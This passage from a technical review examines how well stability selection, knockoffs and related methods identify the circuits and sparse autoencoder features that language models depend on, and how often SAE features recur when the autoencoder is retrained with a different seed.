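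The table assumes that the cut can select both features and that X2 falls below it when its attribution is zero. Whether a cut selects an unused proxy depends on how features are scored. Model A's output has zero gradient with respect to X2, so X2's gradient-based score is zero. But X2's correlation with the output is 0.99, so a correlation-based score would rank it just behind X1 on every subsample.

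With a top-scoring cut, correlated features can crowd out others. Suppose the method keeps 16 components, and 20 near-duplicates of one strong feature all score higher than six weaker features that the model also depends on. The near-duplicates fill all 16 places. If their order varies at random, each has a selection frequency of 80 per cent, and the six weaker features have a frequency of zero. The lasso would probably keep only some of the near-duplicates, leaving room for the weaker features.

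The votes in the image experiments add little new information. Anani and colleagues compute each channel's score once per image, then average the stored scores over different subsets, so 1,000 votes take only 2.4 times as long as finding one ordinary circuit. The votes show how much the scores vary between images, but they can't correct an error present in the scores for every image.

### Varying the settings, or filtering by sign

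*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) explicitly adapts stability selection to circuits, but varies the analyst's settings instead of the data. The method takes a graph of the estimated effects between learned features on a single prompt, prunes it with up to 25 combinations of thresholds, and keeps the edges that remain under every combination. Parekh notes that stability selection's error guarantee doesn't apply here, because the combinations are fixed in advance and not exchangeable.

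All the pruned graphs come from the same set of estimated effects, so an edge with an inflated estimate can survive in all of them. Edges that survived all 25 combinations had an average estimated influence about 70 times that of edges that survived only one. The survival rate therefore partly reflects the size of the estimated influence. The rank correlation between survival rate and an approximate measure of each edge's ablation effect was only 0.29.

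Parekh found evidence that the surviving components affect the output as a group. Replacing their activations with those from a prompt that had a different answer moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random components and 34.2 for all the components that appeared in any pruned graph. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of correlated components within the group.

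Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used resampling to remove edges whose EAP-IG scores had an uncertain sign. They calculated a confidence interval for each edge from ten bootstrap datasets and kept the edge only if the interval was clearly on one side of zero. For GPT-2 on the task of identifying who received an item, 9.1 per cent of edges with non-negligible scores changed sign across ten samples.

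However, their interval is too narrow. The standard deviation of a score across bootstrap datasets already estimates the score's standard error, but they also divide it by √10. A 95 per cent interval computed this way would contain the true average less than half the time. It would also keep shrinking as more bootstrap datasets were added, even with no more real data.

In validation tests on six combinations of model and task, filtering out edges with unstable or negative scores improved the circuits' measured task performance in all six. In four, it worsened a measure of how closely the circuits matched the full model. Filtering can therefore make a circuit better at a task but a worse description of the model. The tests had no planted set of correct edges, so they can't show how many of the removed edges the model used.

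### Knockoffs for SAE features

Knockoffs control error without subsampling. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used them to look for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in the language model Pythia-70M that were associated with whether a film review was positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, the study kept the 512 with the highest average activation over 4,096 sentences from film reviews.

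The method has four steps:

1. Create a synthetic copy of each feature without using the outcome. Swapping any features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged.
2. Fit one model to the originals and copies together. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a lasso penalty on all 1,024 columns.
3. For each feature j, calculate Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, the size of the original's coefficient minus the size of the copy's.
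4. Find the smallest threshold t for which

   (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

   and select the features with W ≥ t. Here q is the target false discovery rate.

A null feature is interchangeable with its copy, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with a W of −t or lower therefore estimates how many null features have a W of t or higher. At q = 0.1, Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. For the ratio to be at most 0.1, no more than 11 features could have had a W of −0.158 or lower. If the method's assumptions hold, the expected share of null features in such a selection is at most 10 per cent.

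### What the 129 selected features show

The outcome in this study was each review's sentiment label, not Pythia's output. A selected feature is therefore predictive of sentiment, but the design cannot show that Pythia depends on it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that a statistical association need not imply causal importance, yet elsewhere describes the method as separating genuine computational patterns from spurious correlations. Supporting that claim would require measuring the model's output under an intervention.

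*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* gives some evidence of how different the two can be. It trained a classifier with a lasso penalty to predict the labels in the same review dataset from GPT-2 small's SAE features. For 116 of the features, it then measured how much increasing each one changed GPT-2 small's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The size of a feature's classifier weight had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the size of its effect, although the signed weights and effects had a correlation of 0.41. The weights gave some information about the direction of an effect but almost none about its size. One pair of words is a narrow measure of sentiment, so the true agreement might be better.

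The knockoff regression also includes only 512 of the 32,768 SAE features, so a feature it selects may be a proxy for one that was left out. Selecting a proxy doesn't count as an error under the 10 per cent target or under stability selection's bound, so neither limits how many are selected.

The guarantee also requires the copies to have the right distribution. Enkhbayar draws them from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE features are often exactly zero, and one of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5.2 per cent of inputs. For example, if a feature equals 1 on 5 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest, a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is negative about 41 per cent of the time and never exactly zero. Swapping the feature with such a copy would noticeably change the distribution of the data, so a null feature's W need not be symmetric around zero. The real false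 discovery rate could therefore be higher or lower than 10 per cent.

Near-duplicate features make the method less able to find real associations. For standardised features, the construction gives each feature a correlation of 1 − s with its own copy, where s can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, use almost the same rule for a network's input variables. If any two features have a correlation of 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.01 and s is at most about 0.02. Because the rule uses the same s for every feature, each copy then has a correlation of at least about 0.98 with its original, even if the original has no near-duplicate. Originals and copies become almost interchangeable in the regression, so many features with real associations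 may fall below the threshold.

If two features are identical, each adds nothing once the other is known, so the method defines both as null. Selecting neither is then correct, even if the label depends entirely on the information they share.

For these reasons, the study doesn't support its conclusion that about 75 per cent of the features carry no signal relevant to the task. The method limits false selections but not missed ones. The features with the most negative W aren't necessarily misleading, despite Enkhbayar's suggestion that they are, because null features produce negative values by chance, and the threshold relies on this. Enkhbayar also used a single random seed, so it isn't clear how many of the 129 features would be selected again with a new set of copies.

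### The closest direct test

Some experiments that resemble the missing one have planted answers. Shah and colleagues planted a blue square as a cue, but they used regressions on random ablations, not stability selection. In *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, Sankaran (2021) applied stability selection to features learned by neural networks, using data whose true causes were known.

Sankaran simulated 10,000 images of tumour tissue from 12 parameters, such as the number of cells and the size of each type. A simulated disease outcome was an exact linear function of these parameters. Three kinds of network learned features from the images, and Sankaran ran stability selection with the lasso to find which combinations of learned features predicted the outcome.

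The networks learned groups of correlated features that responded to several parameters at once, and some parameters had almost no corresponding feature. The method selected features most often when half the images went to training the networks and half to selection. With only a tenth of the images left for selection, it had less power, even though the features may have been better.

This design can show whether learned features contain stable information about an outcome, but not whether stability selection found the features a network uses, because the target was the disease outcome rather than the network's output. Sankaran also combined each network's features into new dimensions before the selection, so a selected dimension didn't correspond to a single unit that someone could ablate.

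Statisticians still regard this area as open. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists several methods that researchers could adapt to find circuits, including sparse regression with penalties on groups of neurons. It also suggests developing multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test needs a network whose use of each feature is known in advance. The simplest way to get one is to set the final weights by hand. A researcher could plant several hundred features in pairs, with correlations of 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1 within a pair. The output could then depend on one member of some pairs, both members of others, the difference between the two members in others, and neither member in the rest. The researcher should also leave a few used features out of the candidate list, to see how often stability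 selection picks their proxies.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) already offers a suitable source of correlated features. It generates artificial activations from known directions, and decides which features are active by drawing correlated Gaussian variables and applying a cutoff to each. The cutoff weakens the correlations, so the researcher would need to check the resulting values. For two features that are each active half the time, a Gaussian correlation of 0.99 gives a correlation of only about 0.91 between their on-off states. An on-off correlation of 0.99 requires a Gaussian correlation of about 0.9999. The sizes of the activations would also have to be nearly the same, since two features that switch on together can still have different values.

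The researcher could then give each method the same inputs and let each select the same number of features:

- stability selection with the lasso, and with a top-scoring cut on attribution scores
- random lasso, with a record of which features were candidates together
- a plain lasso and a plain attribution ranking, each computed once on all the inputs
- ablation of single features, and regression on random ablations

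Comparing stability selection with the two plain methods would show whether repetition improves the results, since a good result might otherwise come entirely from the base selector. A fair comparison with ablation should also account for compute, because ablation requires extra runs of the network, whereas the lasso can reuse activations the researcher has already recorded.

The results should give separate scores for finding the right pair and for finding the right member, since a method can find the right pair but choose the wrong member. They should also compare the number of false selections with the theoretical bound at each correlation and sample size. The experiment would test whether the earlier estimate of about 10,000 inputs at a correlation of 0.99 holds for sparse activations, which are far from Gaussian.

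A second stage could train an SAE on the same network's activations and repeat the comparison with the learned features. The researcher would first have to match the learned features to the planted ones, and similar directions would not be enough to establish a match. Bal suggests a stricter check, which is to ablate each learned feature and divide the drop in its planted counterpart's output by the average change in the other planted features' outputs. A ratio near 1 means the ablation affected the intended feature no more than the rest.

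## Does the answer hold when the features themselves are learned again?

A selection method chooses from a fixed list of candidates. When the candidates are SAE features, the list comes from a training run, and part of it changes if a researcher retrains the SAE on the same activations with a different seed (different random starting weights). Subsampling the inputs can't reveal this, because the selector chooses from the same candidates in every subsample.

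### How often a feature comes back

Researchers usually compare SAEs by direction. A feature has a match if the other SAE contains a feature whose direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used this rule to score individual features. They trained 96 SAEs on the activations of one GPT-2 layer, each with 16,384 features, and changed only the starting weights. For feature i of one SAE, the score is

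p̂ᵢ = (number of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match) / 95

They call a feature stable if this share is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable.

In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a cosine of 0.7 would almost never occur by chance. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a lenient standard for calling two features the same.

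The share of matched features depends heavily on the size of the SAE and the matching rule. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3 per cent for SAEs with only 15 features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports 91.8 per cent with 512 features and 54.5 per cent with 32,768. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counts a match only if each feature is the other's nearest neighbour, and reports 1.1 to 3.9 per cent.

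### Which features matter most

Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features from the SAE's reconstruction and ran GPT-2 on what remained. Unstable features fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent), so the researchers removed four times as many of them. This barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions. Removing far fewer stable features did much more damage. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable features more often had descriptions such as "the phrase 'no longer'".

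Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in seven of ten language models, the most important SAE features were less likely than randomly chosen ones to have a match in another SAE. They ranked features by how much ablating each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Resampling the test articles along with the seeds did not change the result. Keeping the features with the highest ablation scores could therefore select nearly the same features on every subsample, even though most of them would be missing from the next SAE.

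The two findings are compatible, because the reversal comes from only about 1 per cent of features. Language models produce a few extremely large activations, which can put up to 99.9 per cent of a layer's variance along one direction. Both studies mainly used TopK SAEs, which keep the k most active features on each token and do not penalise the size of activations. These SAEs can reconstruct the dominant direction in many ways.

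Suppose an activation vector has a length of 10 along the dominant direction. An SAE can reproduce it with one feature pointing the same way, with an activation of 10, or with two features at 60 degrees on either side, each with an activation of 10. Each feature in the pair contributes 5 along the dominant direction, and their sideways parts, 8.7 and −8.7, cancel. Ablating one of them leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which disrupts the model. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the sideways part of each top feature reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage. The large ablation effect is real, but it depends on how one SAE happened to split the direction.

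A penalty on total activation favours the single feature, because its total activation is 10 instead of 20. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. For an existing SAE, a researcher can exclude from the ranking any features that overlap with the dominant direction, which raised the share to between 77.5 and 96 per cent in the affected models.

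### When only the subspace comes back

A new SAE may represent the same information with different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a subspace fitted to one SAE's unstable features also fitted those of other SAEs well. However, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of 768. Two random 500-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 65 per cent on average, so a subspace this large gives little information about what a particular behaviour depends on.

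A synthetic model illustrates how SAEs trained from different seeds can learn similar subspaces but different features. The model has 32 dimensions and 100 true features, of which 80 have generic directions and 20 lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost every time, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. The subspaces the SAEs learned for those 20 were still more similar than expected by chance.

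The plane is a problem because different combinations of its features can give the same activation vector. Features at 0 and 90 degrees, each with an activation of 1, add up to the same vector as one feature at 45 degrees with an activation of 1.41. If we draw the eight features at random, about half of all activation vectors contain at least two features from the plane.

Rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation, though. If 20 directions in a plane are chosen at random, any other direction in that plane has a 99.7 per cent chance of being within 46 degrees of at least one of them, which is close enough to count as a match. The SAEs probably learned fewer than 20 features for the plane, or features that point partly out of it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the synthetic model doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

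### When features can be consistent

Song and colleagues are more optimistic about recovering single features. They adapt a theorem from sparse coding that requires the spark condition: if two sets of feature activations f and f′ each have at most k non-zero entries, then

A f = A f′ implies f = f′

where the columns of A are the features' directions. The plane violates this condition, as the example with 45 degrees shows. If the condition holds, the SAE uses at most k features at a time and reconstructs the data perfectly, and the data contain enough different combinations, then any two SAEs must learn the same directions, apart from their order and scale.

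For d features with k active at a time, the theorem's set of combinations has k × C(d, k)² members, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the d features. That is 940,800 for 16 features with three active, and more than 10³⁶⁰ for 16,384 features with 64 active. The theorem therefore can't guarantee consistency in a language model.

Song and colleagues measure consistency by pairing the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize their total absolute cosine similarity, then averaging it over the pairs. In a synthetic test with 16 true features, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true directions and standard SAEs scored 0.63. With 160 SAE features for 80 true ones, the score against the true directions was 0.95, but two SAEs scored only 0.77 against each other because different runs used the spare features differently. Disagreement between seeds therefore doesn't always mean that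 an SAE has missed the true features. With 80 SAE features for 800 true ones, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60.

On the language model Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs scored about 0.80. Average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent, so a filter that keeps only consistent features will tend to discard rare ones.

Researchers disagree about which kind of SAE learns the most consistent features when retrained. Song and colleagues rank TopK above the standard SAE, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 per cent of features were stable in a standard SAE and 52 per cent in a TopK SAE with similar sparsity. Gerasimov's standard SAE explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for the TopK SAE. The two studies used different models, settings and measures. In Song's experiment, many of the standard SAE's features also fired very rarely,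 which lowered its average consistency.

### Crowded features and more training data

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity settings. With 64 active features per token, 64 per cent of features had a match in both other SAEs. The share fell to 56 per cent with 128 active features and 3.4 per cent with 256. Requiring a match in both other SAEs is a looser standard than requiring one in 95 per cent of 95 SAEs, since a feature with a 70 per cent chance of reappearing in each other SAE would pass about half the time.

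The best single predictor of a feature's stability was crowding, the average cosine between its direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. A random stable feature was more crowded than a random unstable one 82 per cent of the time. Combining crowding with five other statistics correctly identified the stable feature in 87 per cent of such pairs, compared with 61 per cent for activation frequency alone. The researchers had expected crowded features to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in the choice of directions.

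Crowded features overlap with their neighbours in direction but rarely fire together with them. The typical correlation between a stable feature's activations and those of its nearest neighbour in the same SAE was at most 0.03, compared with 0.90 for its match in another SAE. Crowded features therefore aren't necessarily the near-duplicates that divide the lasso's selections between them.

More training data helps with consistency, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

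| Training tokens | Same counterpart by encoder and decoder | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The encoder weights determine when a feature fires, and the decoder weights are its direction. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE's features have stopped changing. The study doesn't compare two references trained from different seeds, so it can't show how high the match rate would eventually go. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features only if, among other conditions, the training objective has a unique best set of features.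 If two sets are equally good, training on more data doesn't determine which one an SAE learns.

### Repeating the selection across dictionaries

A researcher who wants to know whether a selected feature depends on the SAE's seed can repeat the selection on several SAEs:

1. Train the SAEs on the same layer with different starting weights and a different order of data. Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues kept the order fixed, which may have made their SAEs more alike.
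2. Run the same selector on each SAE, with the same inputs and target.
3. Match the selected features by direction, then check that each pair contributes similar vectors to the activation.
4. Report each feature's selection frequency within its own SAE, and the share of other SAEs that contain a match which the method also selects.
5. If single features don't recur, compare the subspaces that the selected features span, and ablate a recurring subspace as a whole.

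The check in step 3 matters because two features can point the same way but fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablated features and their matches in image models, and counted a success when the two changes in output differed by at most half the size of the first. Only 12 to 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. A cheaper test that needs no ablation predicted the result correctly for about 99 per cent of pairs. It requires

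1 + r² − 2rcρ ≤ 0.25

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of the activations' sizes. At the usual cutoff of c = 0.7, even identical activations give 0.6, so the pair fails. No pair can pass unless cρ is at least 0.87.

One feature may also correspond to two in another SAE, each covering part of its inputs. In an idealised case that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, the original feature and its two parts all have the same direction. If each part accounts for half of the squared activation, its activation similarity with the original is only 0.71. The researcher should count such parts together, as with vote splitting.

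For step 5, the similarity measure from feature subspace stability selection also works across SAEs. Three selected features span at most three dimensions, and two random three-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768 dimensions would overlap by only 0.4 per cent on average. High overlap would therefore be informative, unlike with 500-dimensional subspaces, which overlap substantially by chance.

With ten other SAEs, a recurrence rate of 50 per cent has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds and acknowledges that combining results from several SAEs takes more compute. Stability selection's error bound doesn't apply to the recurrence rate, because SAEs trained on the same text aren't independent samples. Proxies such as "December" for "Christmas" can recur in every SAE, because the correlation comes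 from the text.

### Stability across inputs, seeds and models

A feature can survive new inputs, a new SAE or a retrained model without surviving the other changes. These examples are idealised:

| Feature | Selected on new inputs? | Found by a new SAE? | Used by a retrained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several features that rebuild a dominant direction | Yes | No | No |
| A feature for a rare phrase, active on 1 input in 1,000 | Often not | Yes | Yes |
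| X1, where the retrained model uses its near-duplicate X2 | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second row, a sample of 500 inputs has a 61 per cent chance of containing no example of the phrase.

Variation between inputs can also come from the SAE itself. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same SAE features stayed active. As they raised the number of features a TopK SAE could activate from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent. Rare features were often close to the activation cutoff, so a slight change in wording could push them below it.

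Comparing SAE features between two trained models usually means training a new SAE, so differences in the features could come from the model or from the SAE's random seed. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, SAEs for a model and a lightly pruned version of it shared 50 to 80 per cent of their features, while SAEs trained with different seeds on the same model shared an average of 2.8 per cent. This gap suggests that the SAEs for the original and pruned models started from the same weights. If so, changing the SAE's seed changed the features far more than pruning the model did. A researcher who retrains a model should therefore measure how much the features differ between seeds within each model, and attribute only the differences beyond that to retraining.
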